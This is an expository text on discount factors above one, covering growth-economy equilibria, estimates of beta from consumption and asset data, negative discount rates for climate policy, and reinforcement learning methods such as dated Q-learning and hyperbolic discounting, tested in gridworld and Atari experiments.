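Kocherlakota (1990), in *On the "Discount" Factor in Growth Economies*, proved that a growing economy can have a competitive equilibrium with positive interest rates even when β is above one. The model's consumers live forever and have power utility, as in the first row of the table. In equilibrium, the economy's entire future output must have a finite price, which it does when the interest rate exceeds the growth rate.

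Economists commonly required β to be below one when fitting such models to data. Kocherlakota's result means that this restriction can be wrong for a growing economy, so an estimate above one is not by itself a sign of error.

According to *A Path Through the Wilderness* (Duarte, 2013), Cambridge economists of the 1930s, including Frank Ramsey, opposed discounting the utility of future generations. But postwar growth economists used a discount factor because their models technically required one.

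The same growth condition appears in economies where people differ. *Equilibrium Selection in Pure Bubble Models by Dividend Injection* (2023) reviews an example from Kocherlakota (1992) in which two agents take turns being rich while total output grows by a factor G. They can trade an asset that never pays anything, but they cannot sell it short. The asset can have a positive price in equilibrium only if βG^(1−σ) < 1 and interest rates would otherwise be low. The interest rate then equals the growth rate, so the market value of all future output is infinite although each agent's utility is finite. The finite-price test therefore holds for identical consumers but can fail when some consumers want to borrow and can't.

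### When the consumer chooses the growth rate

So far we have taken growth as given, but in a decision problem it depends on the policy, so we need a condition that covers every policy. Alvarez and Stokey (1998), in *Dynamic programming with homogeneous functions*, proved the main results of dynamic programming for problems that look the same at every scale. In these problems, multiplying the state and the action by k multiplies the reward by k^θ, for some θ of at most one, and leaves the choice otherwise unchanged. Power utility has θ = 1 − σ.

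Suppose the state can grow by a factor of at most α per step and θ is positive. The growth condition is then

βα^θ < 1.

The proof measures the gap between two guesses at the value function relative to the size of the state. Tomorrow's state is at most α times as large as today's, so if two guesses differ by at most d‖x‖^θ at every state x, the updated guesses differ by at most βα^θ · d‖x‖^θ. When βα^θ < 1, each update is therefore a contraction in these units, even though rewards have no upper bound. The lecture slides in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Introduction to Dynamic Optimization* treat the case θ = 1, where the condition is αβ < 1.

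If θ is negative, as it is when σ exceeds one, fast growth cannot make total utility infinite, but shrinking consumption can drive it to minus infinity. The consumer can avoid plans that shrink, so the best value is finite as long as one available plan grows fast enough. *Equilibrium existence in a discrete-time endogenous growth model* (2024) applies Alvarez and Stokey's tools to an economy that accumulates both human and physical capital.

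A saver shows how this works with β above one. Wealth that the saver does not spend grows by a factor R each year. By the lending condition, the best plan has consumption growing by g, where g^σ = βR. If the saver spends a fraction s of wealth every year, wealth grows by R(1 − s), which must also equal g, so s = 1 − g/R. A best plan exists if g is below R, which is the same as βR^(1−σ) < 1. With β = 1.02 and σ = 3:

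| Interest rate | Growth of consumption | Share of wealth spent each year |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 3.0% | 3.8% |
| 3% | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| 1% | 1.0% | 0.003% |
| 0% | – | No best plan |

When wealth earns a 7 percent return, the saver behaves much like an ordinary endowment fund. At 1 percent, a saver with a million spends about 33 in the first year. At zero, the saver wants consumption to grow by 0.7 percent a year even though wealth earns nothing, and can always do better by postponing a little more consumption.

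A β above one fails subtly in an economy that stops growing. *Limit of the Solutions for the Finite Horizon Problems* (2008) models a planner with log utility whose capital k produces output k^α, where α is now a number between zero and one and β can take any value below 1/α. When the last date is far away, the planner saves a share of output close to αβ for most of the time. If α is 1/3 and β is 1.5, that share is one half, and consumption settles at 0.354.

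Saving only a third of output would support consumption of 0.385 for ever, about 9 percent more than the limiting plan does. A planner with a last date has a reason to save more than that, because the accumulated capital is consumed at the end, when β^t is largest. Without a last date, that final consumption never happens, so following the limiting plan for ever gives less consumption at every date than running the capital down once and saving a third from then on. Koopmans's limit, a utility discount rate of zero, suits an economy like this one, where consumption levels off.

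### Random growth and random factors

If β and growth both depend on the state of the economy, the spectral radius test applies to the matrix with entries

β(i) g(i, j)^(1−σ) P(i, j).

The earlier chain with factors of 0.95 and 1.02 and a persistence of 0.99 had a spectral radius of 1.011, so a constant reward had infinite value. If consumption grows by 2 percent a year and σ is 2, every entry of its matrix is divided by 1.02, the radius falls to 0.991, and lifetime utility is finite.

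In models like that of Albuquerque and colleagues, the test raises each discount factor to the power 1/(1 − 1/ψ), where ψ measures the willingness to shift consumption between dates. This power grows without bound as ψ falls towards one. At ψ = 1.01 it is 101, which turns a factor of 1.01 into 2.73 and a factor of 0.99 into 0.36. De Groot and colleagues found in 2018 that responses to discount factor shocks can explode as ψ approaches one. In their own version of the model, β always stays below one and the explosion does not occur. Stachurski and Zhang point out that their test explains this too, since the growing power pushes factors below one towards zero.

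When β is constant and the logarithm of growth is normal, with mean μ, variance s² and no link between years, the condition becomes

β < exp((σ − 1)μ − (σ − 1)²s²/2).

Pepin (2016), in *The subjective discount factor and the coefficient of relative risk aversion*, derives the limit on β from the requirement that share prices be positive and finite. The paper also covers growth that is correlated between years. Higher average growth raises the limit if σ is above one. More volatile growth lowers it, because a risk-averse consumer gives heavy weight to a run of bad years.

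With μ = 0.0172 and s² = 0.00125, the usual values for the United States, the limit on β is 1.110 at σ = 10 and 0.409 at σ = 55. If half of each year's shock carries over to the next year's growth, these limits fall to 1.066 and 0.095. Pepin concludes that β and σ cannot both be high, which is true for σ above about 28. For σ between one and about 28, the formula allows a β greater than one, as Kocherlakota's result would suggest. Pepin gives β = 0.9 and σ = 30 as a case with no equilibrium, but this does not fit the formula, because the limit at σ = 30 is 0.974. At σ = 40, the limit is 0.756, so there is no equilibrium with β = 0.9.

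### Estimates of β above one

Economists can use the lending condition to estimate β. For any asset with gross return R, the average of β(c_(t+1)/c_t)^(−σ)R should be one. QuantEcon's *Estimating Euler Equations by Generalized Method of Moments* starts from this equation. The method picks the β and σ that bring the averages for several assets as close to one as possible.

American data raise estimates of β. Consumption has grown steadily while safe real rates have been low. A consumer with σ above one who expects to be richer should want to borrow, and low rates would make them borrow more, unless they care more about the future than the present. Philippe Weil named this the risk-free rate puzzle in 1989. Each σ implies a particular β, given Pepin's figures for growth and a safe real rate of 1 percent, which is close to the average that Farmer and colleagues found for three-month bills.

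| σ | β that fits a 1% safe rate | Upper limit on β | Price of a claim to all consumption, as a multiple of this year's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.022 | 1.017 | Infinite |
| 5 | 1.062 | 1.061 | Infinite |
| 10 | 1.105 | 1.110 | 216 |
| 15 | 1.113 | 1.126 | 91 |
| 30 | 0.945 | 0.974 | 33 |

The fitted β is above one for every σ between about 0.6 and 27. Pepin reports that most estimates of σ lie between 1 and 3, and in that range the fitted β is also too high for an equilibrium to exist. American shares sold for roughly 20 to 30 times their dividends through most of the twentieth century. The model comes close to that ratio only when σ is about 30, where the fitted β is below one again. In this model, then, a β above one is supported by the low safe rate but not by share prices.

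Direct estimates vary just as much. Lettau and Ludvigson (2009) fitted the model to postwar American data and found a β of 1.41 and a σ of 89.8 using two assets, and 1.39 and 87.2 after adding six share portfolios. Parra-Alvarez, Posch and Schrimpf (2021) report these figures in *Peso Problems in the Estimation of the C-CAPM*, and estimate a β of 0.84 and a σ of 147.1 from quarterly data on the same kinds of assets from 1951 to 2016. Few economists believe σ is near 100, so a β estimated alongside such a value is weak evidence about how people weigh the future.

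Parra-Alvarez and colleagues think the estimates are wrong because investors feared disasters that never happened. Economists call this a peso problem, after the market for the Mexican currency. Suppose the true β is 0.97 and σ is 4. Consumption grows by 2 percent in a normal year, but each year there is a 1.7 percent chance of a disaster that also cuts it by 40 percent. Lenders value a payment that would arrive even in a disaster, so the safe rate is only about 0.2 percent. An economist who knew σ but saw only normal years would estimate β as 1.02⁴/1.0016, or about 1.08.

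Parra-Alvarez and colleagues tested the effect on 5,000 simulated samples of 50 years, with a true β of 0.97 and a true σ of 4. In the samples without a disaster, the estimates averaged 1.17 for β and 804.6 for σ. When they added constants for disaster risk to the equations for the American data, they estimated β at 0.99 and σ at 4.6, and the average pricing error fell from 1.7 to 0.3 percent.

This explains the data better than a preference for later consumption does, though the extra constants would have improved the fit in any case. Data are unlikely to settle the matter soon. At a rate of 1.7 disasters a century, a 60-year sample should contain about one, and the United States had none of the assumed size between 1900 and 2008.

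### Can anyone prefer the future?

The other evidence for a β above one is that many people, when choosing between sequences, prefer to have the best outcome last. Loewenstein and Prelec (1993), in *Preferences for Sequences of Outcomes*, offered students a dinner at a good French restaurant in either one month or two. Of those who liked French food best, 80 percent chose one month. When a dinner at a local Greek restaurant was added in the other month, 57 percent of them wanted the Greek dinner first.

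No single β fits both answers. If utility is a discounted sum, preferring the French dinner sooner implies a β below one, and putting the Greek dinner first implies a β above one. The students seem to have cared about the shape of the sequence, which a sum of separate utilities cannot represent. A preference for improvement is therefore real but poor evidence for a discount factor above one. The three of Halevy's students whose factors were above one are better evidence, but such students were rare.

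The oldest objection is that someone who did not discount utility would put off consuming forever. The economist Pavel Potužák describes a version that goes back to Olson and Bailey in 1981. If the interest rate is above the utility discount rate, an individual should cut present consumption to zero or plan for infinite consumption in the infinitely distant future. Real people do neither, so on this argument their discount rate must be positive.

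The saver with β = 1.02 is a counterexample to this objection. At an interest rate of 7 percent, that saver spends 3.8 percent of wealth a year, because σ is 3 and an extra unit of consumption is worth much more in a lean year than in a rich one. The objection does hold if σ is one or less. It also holds for rewards like the prize in an earlier section, which the holder takes all at once and whose marginal value does not fall as they grow.

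A harder objection is that the result depends on permanent growth, which nobody can guarantee. With β = 1.02 and σ = 3, consumption has to grow by just under 1 percent a year forever. The effective horizon, here the sum of the growth-adjusted weights, is 26 years when growth is 3 percent, 51 years at 2 percent, 101 at 1.5 percent and about 10,200 at 1 percent. An error of half a percentage point in the long-run growth forecast could determine whether the consumer should spend freely or almost nothing.

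A defender of such preferences can answer that factors below one have the same weakness. A β of 0.99 gives an infinite total if consumption grows by 3 percent and σ is 0.5, or if it shrinks by 2 percent and σ is 2. This is true, but when growth is zero only factors below one give a finite total, and growth per head was close to zero for most of history.

### Negative rates for climate damage

Arguments about the distant future usually start from the Ramsey formula, which is the lending condition in approximate form:

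r = δ + σ × growth rate,

where δ = 1/β − 1 is the discount rate on utility. The 1.4 percent in Stern's report comes from a δ of 0.1 percent, a σ of one and growth of 1.3 percent. The formula offers two ways to get a negative r. One is a δ far enough below zero, and the other is falling consumption.

In an economy that is certain to grow, a high β cannot justify a negative r. Lifetime utility is finite only if r exceeds the growth rate, so any β large enough to make r negative also makes total utility infinite. Believing that future people's utility should count for more than our own is therefore a reason for a lower rate, but not a negative one.

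The best-known proposal for a negative rate does not rely on a β above one. Fleurbaey and Zuber (2013), in *Climate Policies Deserve a Negative Discount Rate*, argue from uncertainty about growth, from climate policies that pay most in bad scenarios, and from the vulnerability of the poorest. Suppose that consumption will either grow by 2 percent a year for ever or shrink by 1 percent a year for ever, with equal probability, and that σ is 2 and δ is 0.1 percent. The weight on a unit of goods t years ahead is its average weight over the two scenarios, which implies these yearly rates:

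| Years ahead | Yearly discount rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% |
| 50 | −0.6% |
| 100 | −1.2% |
| 200 | −1.6% |

After a hundred years, the bad scenario supplies more than 99 percent of the weight, because an extra unit of consumption is worth far more to impoverished descendants than to rich ones. Fleurbaey and Zuber go further and argue that the long-run rate should follow the worst scenario for the most disadvantaged people. Inequality between those who pay for a policy and those it protects can also lower the rate. If the protected group consumes half as much, each unit counts four times as much at σ = 2, which over a century is equivalent to lowering the yearly rate by 1.4 percentage points.

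The blog post *a negative discount rate for climate* (2012) objects that a present value at a negative rate is finite only if the benefits shrink fast enough. In the example, the long-run rate approaches −1.9 percent, so benefits would have to shrink by more than 1.9 percent a year or end at some date. A sea wall that lasts two centuries can therefore still be valued, but a permanent benefit that shrinks more slowly has no finite present value. Total utility in the bad scenario is minus infinity anyway, because consumption there shrinks forever.

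Gollier (2014), in *Discounting and Growth*, agrees that uncertain growth lowers the rate and that persistent shocks justify lower rates for more distant dates. But if climate damage is greatest when consumption is high, protection mostly benefits people who need it least, and the rate should include a premium for that risk. Fleurbaey and Zuber's case depends on the opposite correlation, with damage greatest when consumption is low. A booming economy emits more and has more to lose, which supports Gollier's premium, but a severe climate shock could itself reduce consumption. The sign of the long-run rate depends more on which of these effects dominates than on β.

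A negative rate can also apply to only some goods. The Skoll Centre's *Re-evaluating Investment Risk & Return* quotes Costanza and colleagues, who argue for a negative rate on goods and services that rely almost entirely on natural capital, such as forests and fisheries, because these become more valuable as they grow scarce. If ordinary goods carry a rate of 2 percent and the value of a wetland's services rises by 3 percent a year relative to them, the rate on the services is 1.02/1.03 − 1, or about −1 percent. A planner who instead includes the rising value in the rewards should discount at 2 percent, since also using the lower rate would count the scarcity twice.

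## Computing and learning policies under varying factors

With a constant discount factor, a planner can update one table of values until it stops changing. If the factor follows a known schedule, each date has its own table. A problem without a last date then has infinitely many tables, so the planner can compute only a finite number of them.

### Backward induction from a cut-off date

The planner picks a cut-off date H, ignores every reward from then on, and sets the estimated value V̂_H(s) to zero in every state. It then works backward to date 0 using the Bellman equation for each date. At each date, it computes an action value for every state and action, which is the reward plus the discounted value of what follows. The highest action value in each state is the estimate V̂_t(s), and the action that attains it is the best action. Chen and Allen give this algorithm for discount factors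 that also depend on the transition.

The work is the same as for H updates with a constant factor, but the tables take more memory. A robot with four moves in each of 24 cells has 96 action values in a stationary problem and 19,200 over 200 dates. The planner can save most of this space by keeping only the chosen action for each state and date, because each date's values are needed only to compute those of the date before. A repeating schedule needs even less. If the factors alternate forever between 1.02 and 0.95, two tables are enough, and each pair of updates shrinks the error by 3.1 percent.

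Seen from date t, the weights on all dates from H onward add up to Γ(t, H)S_H, so if no reward is larger than R in absolute value, the cut-off error in V̂_t is at most Γ(t, H)S_H R. Chen and Allen prove that the error vanishes as H grows, using a looser bound that multiplies the largest factors available at each date.

The largest reward in the machine example from the first section is 10. On the alternating schedule starting with the factor 1.02, the true value of a good machine is 436.6.

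| Cut-off date | Weight beyond it | Bound on the error | Actual error for a good machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 29.7 | 297 | 197 |
| 100 | 13.5 | 135 | 90 |
| 200 | 2.8 | 28 | 19 |
| 400 | 0.12 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

The bound is about 1.5 times the error because the machine earns 6.67 a day on average, not 10. Bringing the bound below 1 takes 412 dates, compared with 104 for a constant factor of 0.95.

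The computed policy can be correct with a much earlier cut-off than accurate values require. With a cut-off at date 2, repairing a worn machine at date 0 has a computed value of 10.2 and running it 8.08, so the first action is already correct. The bound also limits what an owner can lose by following the computed policy up to date H and doing anything afterwards. The best policy earns at most V̂₀ plus the bound, and the owner earns at least V̂₀ because the machine's rewards are never negative.

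A cut-off that is late enough for date 0 may be too early for later dates. With cumulative factors of 1/(t + 1)², stopping at date 1,000 leaves out a total weight of about 0.001 when discounted to date 0, but about 10 when discounted to date 99.

### Q-learning with one table per date

Backward induction requires the transition probabilities. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, estimates action values from experience instead. Suppose a learner takes action a in state s at date t, receives r and lands in s′. In the dated version, the learner then changes one entry of the table for date t:

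Q_t(s, a) ← Q_t(s, a) + α [ r + γ_(t+1) max over a′ of Q_(t+1)(s′, a′) − Q_t(s, a) ],

where the step size α is between zero and one. If the old estimate is 40, the reward 10, the factor 1.02, the best estimate at the next date 50 and α is 0.1, the new information points to 10 + 51 = 61 and the estimate moves a tenth of the way there, to 42.1. Ordinary Q-learning uses the same rule with a single table and a single factor.

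Chen and Allen prove that the dated tables converge with probability one if the horizon is finite, the learner tries every action in every reachable state at every date infinitely often, and the step sizes for each entry have an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares. The infinite sum lets the learner correct any bad starting guess, and the finite sum of squares lets the noise average out. A learner usually meets the second condition by occasionally taking a random action. The tables converge to the result of backward induction with the same cut-off, so the error in the last table remains.

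Discount factors above one do not prevent convergence here because every chain of estimates ends at date H. The table for the last step is a running average of rewards alone, so it converges whatever the factors are. The table before it then has a target that converges, so it converges too, and so on back to date 0. To prove convergence, Chen and Allen pick a number η slightly above the largest factor, multiply the rewards at date t by η^t and divide every factor by η. All the new factors are below one, so the usual contraction argument applies.

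The rescaling also suggests how slow learning can be. With a largest factor of 1.05 and 200 steps, it multiplies rewards near the end, and the noise that the proof has to allow for, by more than 16,000. The theorem guarantees convergence but does not bound the number of samples needed.

Q-learning also tends to overestimate because it takes the maximum over noisy estimates, and the largest of these is usually too large. Some variants therefore keep several tables, update one at random at each step, and use the average or the minimum of their estimates inside the maximum. Chen and Allen's theorem covers these variants as long as the combining rule gives the ordinary maximum when all the tables agree, and its output never changes by more than the largest change in any single estimate.

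### Policy gradients and trust regions

Tables become too large when there are many states, and learners then use a neural network whose parameters determine the probability π_t(a | s) of each action. The network can take the date as an extra input, so that it shares what it learns between dates. Policy gradient methods adjust the parameters in the direction that raises the value fastest. On a schedule, that direction is

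∇V_t(s) = E[ Σ Γ(t, i) A_i(s_i, a_i) ∇ln π_i(a_i | s_i) ],

where the sum runs over dates i from t on. The advantage A_i(s, a) is the value of taking action a at date i minus the value of following the policy. The formula raises the probability of actions that do better than the policy's average.

The policy gradient differs from the textbook formula in that the values depend on the date and Γ(t, i) replaces γ^(i−t). The value at date t is the average of the action values weighted by their probabilities, and differentiating it gives two terms. One comes from the change in the action probabilities at date t, and the other is γ_(t+1) times the expected gradient at the next date. Repeating this step for later dates multiplies the factors together, which gives Γ(t, i). If the factor is 1.02 for fifty steps, an action at date 50 has 2.7 times the weight of one at date 0, so noise in late rewards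 affects the gradient more.

A large step along the gradient can make the policy worse, because the advantages describe the old policy. Trust-region policy optimisation, a method that John Schulman and colleagues published in 2015, limits how far each update can go. It estimates the improvement by averaging the advantages of the new policy's actions over the states that the old policy visits. Chen and Allen show that this estimate is wrong by at most

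4Aα² Σ (i − t) Γ(t, i),

where A is now the largest absolute advantage, and α is the largest distance between the two policies' probabilities in any state from date t on. If the factors depend on the transition, the bound uses the product of the largest factor at each date instead of Γ(t, i).

The terms come from coupling the two policies so that they choose the same action at each step with probability at least 1 − α. The probability that they have chosen different actions before date i is then at most (i − t)α, and they can reach different states only if this happens. If they do, the average advantage of the new policy's actions is at most 2αA in absolute value on either path, so the two averages differ by at most 4αA.

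The sum has to be bounded at every date, and Chen and Allen make this an extra assumption. For factors that depend only on the date, it already follows from their assumption that the remaining weights have a common bound B. Grouping the terms by how many steps ahead they start gives

Σ (i − t) Γ(t, i) = Γ(t, t+1)S_(t+1) + Γ(t, t+2)S_(t+2) + … ≤ B(S_t − 1) ≤ B(B − 1).

With a constant factor, the sum equals the limit B(B − 1). At a factor of 0.95, B is 20 and both are 380. On the alternating schedule, when the next factor is 1.02, the sum is about 4,110 and the limit is about 4,180.

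When factors depend on the transition, the extra assumption excludes some cases. The product of the largest factors can shrink to zero as slowly as 1/n, which makes the sum of these products infinite, even though no single trajectory includes all those large factors.

When the problem has a last date, the assumption always holds, but the constant can be large. Over 200 steps, the sum is about 17,400 if the largest factor is 0.999 and about 394,000 if it is 1.02. For the same error bound, an update with 1.02 could change the policy's probabilities by only about a fifth as much as one with 0.999. Chen and Allen did not test these results with a neural network, though Chen had reported in 2023 that proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a simpler relative of the trust-region method, works with time-varying factors in portfolio problems.

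### A gridworld with wind

Chen and Allen tested dated Q-learning on an 8-by-3 grid. A robot starts at (1, 1) and has to reach (8, 3), moving one cell up, down, left or right at each step. If it moves into an edge, it stays where it is. Each move earns −10 plus random noise with a standard deviation of about 3, so the best policy is to arrive in as few moves as possible. An episode lasts at most 200 steps.

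Wind blows in three of the columns on a six-step cycle and pushes the robot left before it makes its own move.

| Column | Push | Steps without wind, counted modulo 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 cells | 0 |
| 6 | 3 cells | 1, 2, 3 and 4 |
| 7 | 4 cells | 5 |

The calm spells allow a robot in column 5 at step 6 to be in column 6 from step 7 to step 10, in column 7 at step 11 and in column 8 at step 12. Without wind, nine moves would be enough.

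Chen and Allen compared four settings of the discount factor:

- 0.999 for every transition;
- 1.02 for a transition that ends in cell (3, 1) or (4, 2), and 0.999 otherwise;
- the same, but with 1.02 only during the first 50 steps;
- 1.05 for those transitions during the first 50 steps, and 0.999 otherwise.

They first ran backward induction, with the dynamics known, on the first three settings, and the best path took 12 steps each time. When the two cells had a factor of 1.02, whether for all 200 steps or for the first 50, the path went around both. The detour adds no steps, because a robot that goes up to the top row first and then right still reaches column 5 at step 6.

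Chen and Allen then ran the learning algorithms without giving them the dynamics. The learner took a random action 5 percent of the time and used a constant step size of 0.1. Every 500 episodes, they checked the path recommended by the current estimates, and they counted a run as converged once this path took 12 steps and stayed at that length. Each combination of algorithm and setting had 100 runs of 50,000 episodes. The table gives the averages for Q-learning with a separate Q-table for each date.

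| Factor on the two cells | Noise in each reward | Episodes to converge | Standard deviation of returns before then | Final paths through either cell, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 3.04 | 6,140 | 657 | 88 |
| 1.02 | 3.04 | 6,185 | 963 | 23 |
| 1.02, first 50 steps | 3.04 | 6,495 | 759 | 19 |
| 1.05, first 50 steps | 3.04 | 6,195 | 960 | 2 |
| 1.02 | 0.61 | 5,990 | 888 | 0 |
| 1.02, first 50 steps | 0.61 | 5,920 | 734 | 0 |

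Ordinary Q-learning, which used only a constant discount factor of 0.999, never converged. Its returns had a standard deviation of 39, almost exactly what noise alone produces over 200 moves, so the robot practically never reached the target. A single table gives one action for each cell, but the robot has to wait in column 6 for several steps and then move right.

Dated Q-learning needed about 1.2 million moves to converge. Episodes averaged 199 moves, so nearly all of them ran to the time limit before convergence. Backward induction computes each of the same 19,200 entries once.

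Keeping several tables made avoidance more reliable but slowed learning. With a discount factor of 1.02 on the two cells and the larger noise, averaging six tables cut the number of paths through the cells from 23 to 1, but it took about 36,000 episodes because each table received a sixth of the updates. Taking the minimum of six tables left 6 such paths after about 29,000 episodes. Averaging the last six estimates from one table took about 8,000 episodes but gave 28 such paths. Successive estimates share most of their noise, so averaging them removes little of it.

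### What the gridworld shows about discounting

Ordinary Q-learning failed because it ignored the date, while the dated version succeeded with every discount setting, including a constant factor of 0.999. Comparing the two therefore shows that dated tables help when the wind changes, but not that varying the discount factor helps. Only the differences between the four settings are evidence about the effect of varying the factor.

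Those differences show that a factor above one can steer the robot. The factor multiplies the value of everything that follows, which is negative here. A robot that enters (3, 1) at step 2 has ten moves left, with a total value of about −99.6. Raising the factor on that transition from 0.999 to 1.02 lowers the value of entering (3, 1) by 0.021 × 99.6, or about 2.1, which is a fifth of the penalty for one move. A factor of 1.05 lowers it by about 5.1.

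This also explains why noise mattered. Many paths tie at 12 steps, and the factor only has to break the tie. But with a constant step size of 0.1, noise in the current reward alone gives each estimate a standard deviation of about 0.7, and errors in the later tables add to that. Noise of this size can hide a penalty of 2.1 but rarely hides one of 5.1. The convergence theorem requires a shrinking step size, which would have averaged out more of the noise, so the theorem does not cover this experiment.

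With positive rewards, the same factor would attract the robot. If each move earned 10, a robot on (3, 1) could keep pushing against the bottom edge and multiply all later rewards by 1.02 at every step. Over 200 steps, its discounted rewards would total about 25,700, compared with 1,800 at a factor of 0.999. A designer who wants the robot to avoid a cell has to know whether the value that follows is positive or negative. The effect also shrinks as that value approaches zero. With negative rewards, entering a cell with a factor of 1.02 one move from the target would lower the return by only 0.2.

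With the actual negative rewards, staying on (3, 1) gives a return of −25,700 rather than +25,700. This return is finite only because the episode ends after 200 steps, when the discount weight 1.02^200 is about 52. Without a last date, staying there forever would have a value of minus infinity, although the best policy would still reach the target with a finite value. The settings that limit the high factor to the first 50 steps keep every policy's value finite even without a last date. Staying on the cell for 200 steps then gives a return of about −4,600 with 1.02 and −18,100 with 1.05. The standard deviations in the table follow the same order, apart from a near tie between the two largest.

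A plain penalty would also have kept the best path out of the two cells, with less variance. If the factor stayed at 0.999 and each entry into either cell carried an extra penalty of 2, the best path would avoid them, and 200 moves spent on (3, 1) would lose about 2,200. The planner would also know the size of the penalty in advance. Chen and Allen present varying factors as a way to shape the optimal policy without altering the rewards. This is useful when the designer can't change the rewards, but otherwise it seems a roundabout way to discourage visits to two cells.

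Reward shaping, the earlier method of adding the discounted change in a number Φ to each reward, leaves the best policy unchanged and can make it easier to find. In the gridworld, Φ could be −10 times the number of cells between the robot and the target. A move towards the target would then earn about 0 instead of −10, and a gust that left the robot two cells further away would earn about −30 immediately, before the loss had worked its way back through the tables. When there is a last date, Chen and Allen set the final factor to zero, so no term is left over at the end.

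The best policy can change if a designer uses a discount factor of 1.02 for the two cells but leaves 0.999 in the shaping term. Cell (3, 1) is seven cells from the target, so its Φ is −70, and the mismatch gives the robot an extra reward of 0.021 × 70, or about 1.5, each time it enters. That cancels most of the 2.1 penalty that the higher factor was meant to impose.

### Learning under other discount functions

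Other researchers have developed learning methods for hyperbolic weights and their relatives. Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, worked in continuous time. They treat the discount function S(t) as the probability that the process is still running at time t. Its hazard rate α(t) = −S′(t)/S(t), the chance per unit of time that the process ends now, then plays the part that the forward rate plays for bonds. For a state x and control u, the value function satisfies

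α(t)V(x, t) = max over u of { R(x, u, t) + the expected rate of change of V },

which is the Bellman equation for very short steps. The value depends on the time because α does.

A hyperbolic discount function arises when the hazard is constant but unknown. If the decision maker's beliefs about it follow a gamma distribution with parameters α₀ and β₀, the expected survival probability is 1/(1 + t/β₀)^α₀, and the expected hazard after surviving to time t is α₀/(β₀ + t). With α₀ = 2 and β₀ = 10, the expected hazard falls from 0.2 to 0.1 after ten units of time, because surviving is evidence that the hazard is low. Schultheis and colleagues prove that values are finite for bounded rewards if α₀ is above one. If α₀ is one or less, rewards that always exceed some positive number have infinite value. For example, α₀ = β₀ = 1 gives the weights 1/(1 + t), whose sum is infinite.

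To solve the equation, they train a neural network to represent V(x, t). They draw random states and times, measure how much the two sides of the equation differ, and adjust the network to reduce the squared difference. They also infer the discount function from behaviour. When someone switches from one action to another, the two must be equally good at that moment, so they look for discount parameters that make them equal at every observed switch. Both methods worked on two simulated problems. Their derivation never uses the sign of α(t), so the equation would have the same form with a negative rate, but S(t) would no longer be a probability of survival.

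William Fedus and colleagues (2019) built hyperbolic weights from constant discount factors. A suitable average of γ^t over many values of γ equals 1/(1 + t), so an agent can learn a separate value function for each factor and average them. Their agent used the same average at every date, which restarts the hyperbola at each step. This kind of discounting makes people drop their plans. Moghimi and colleagues keep the separate value functions but shift the weights over time. If 0.5 and 0.9 start with equal weight, 0.9 has 95 percent of the weight by date 5, and the one-step factor has risen from 0.70 to 0.88. An agent that uses these weights sticks to the plan it made at date 0.

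The two agents played 50 Atari video games, with three runs per game and 40 million frames of training, a fifth of the usual amount. The agent with shifting weights did better in 39 games. The average improvement was 39.9 percent and the median 18.1 percent, so a few games with very large gains raised the average. The advantage was still considerable against an agent that also knew the time but restarted its weights at every step. This is good evidence that an agent with hyperbolic weights should keep track of time, but it does not show that hyperbolic weights are better than a constant factor in these games.

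In a second experiment, the agent manages savings and can buy an early goal for 100 or a late one for 150. If the two are equally valuable, the agent buys whichever it can afford, whether it uses hyperbolic weights or a constant discount factor. If the late goal is worth twice as much, the agent buys the early one much more often with hyperbolic weights than with a constant factor.

Moghimi and colleagues also bound the loss from approximate backward induction. An error at date t counts in proportion to the weight on date t. They assume that weights never rise, but the same reasoning applies to an agent that maximises expected reward with some factors above one. If each date's update is off by at most ε, the value at date 0 is off by at most S₀ε, and the resulting policy loses at most twice that. This bound on the policy's loss is about 130ε on the alternating schedule, compared with 40ε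 at a constant factor of 0.95.

In infinite-horizon problems, the switch to a constant discount factor works like a cap on the one-step factor. With discount weights of 1/(1 + t) and a cap of 0.95, the switch comes after 19 steps. The cap would also lower every factor above one to 0.95, so it does not suit a schedule with temporarily negative discount rates.

Methods that learn a value function also struggle when the weights depend on delay, because the Bellman equation no longer holds. *UGAE* (2023) adapts the usual way of estimating advantages to arbitrary discount functions, but Ko and Huh (2026) consider it a heuristic in *Beyond the Bellman Recursion*. Their own method uses no value function. It first trains a rough policy by simulating the process and following the gradient of the discounted total reward. To choose an action at a given state and time, it simulates many paths from there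 under the rough policy, weighting rewards by their delay from that moment. It measures how much the total would change if the starting state changed slightly, and uses this to pick the action with the best combination of immediate reward and effect on the state. This rule for choosing actions comes from Lev Pontryagin's work on optimal control.

Ko and Huh tested the method on problems with five-dimensional states by comparing its results with reference solutions. When the discount weights depend on the delay or the decision date, the reference solution is the equilibrium between the decision-maker's successive selves.

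| Problem | Weights | PPO | Rough policy only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering to a target | Gamma survival, β₀ = 0.2 | 0.251 | 0.038 | 0.015 |
| Consumption in a portfolio problem | Hyperbolic in the delay | 0.466 | 0.232 | 0.003 |
| Consuming a random resource | Hyperbolic, with impatience that rises and falls | 0.289 | 0.131 | 0.007 |

The figures are average errors in the action. PPO learned only from samples, whereas the full method could differentiate through a simulator of the process, so part of the gap comes from the extra information. Two neural-network methods that had the equations also had larger errors than the full method on all three problems, between 0.06 and 1.1.

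In the steering problem, where the weights depend on the date, the dynamic programming recursion still holds, as Ko and Huh acknowledge, and only the stationary solution is lost. Their statement that departing from a constant rate breaks standard dynamic programming is therefore too strong for this problem. Backward induction would solve a small version of it exactly, so the gains in that row come from better approximation in a continuous problem.

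Their method requires a differentiable simulator or a differentiable learned model of the process. It covers finite horizons and assumes only that the discount weights are bounded and continuous, so the discount rate can be negative for part of the time. The weights decrease over time in all three problems, so the method remains untested with negative rates.
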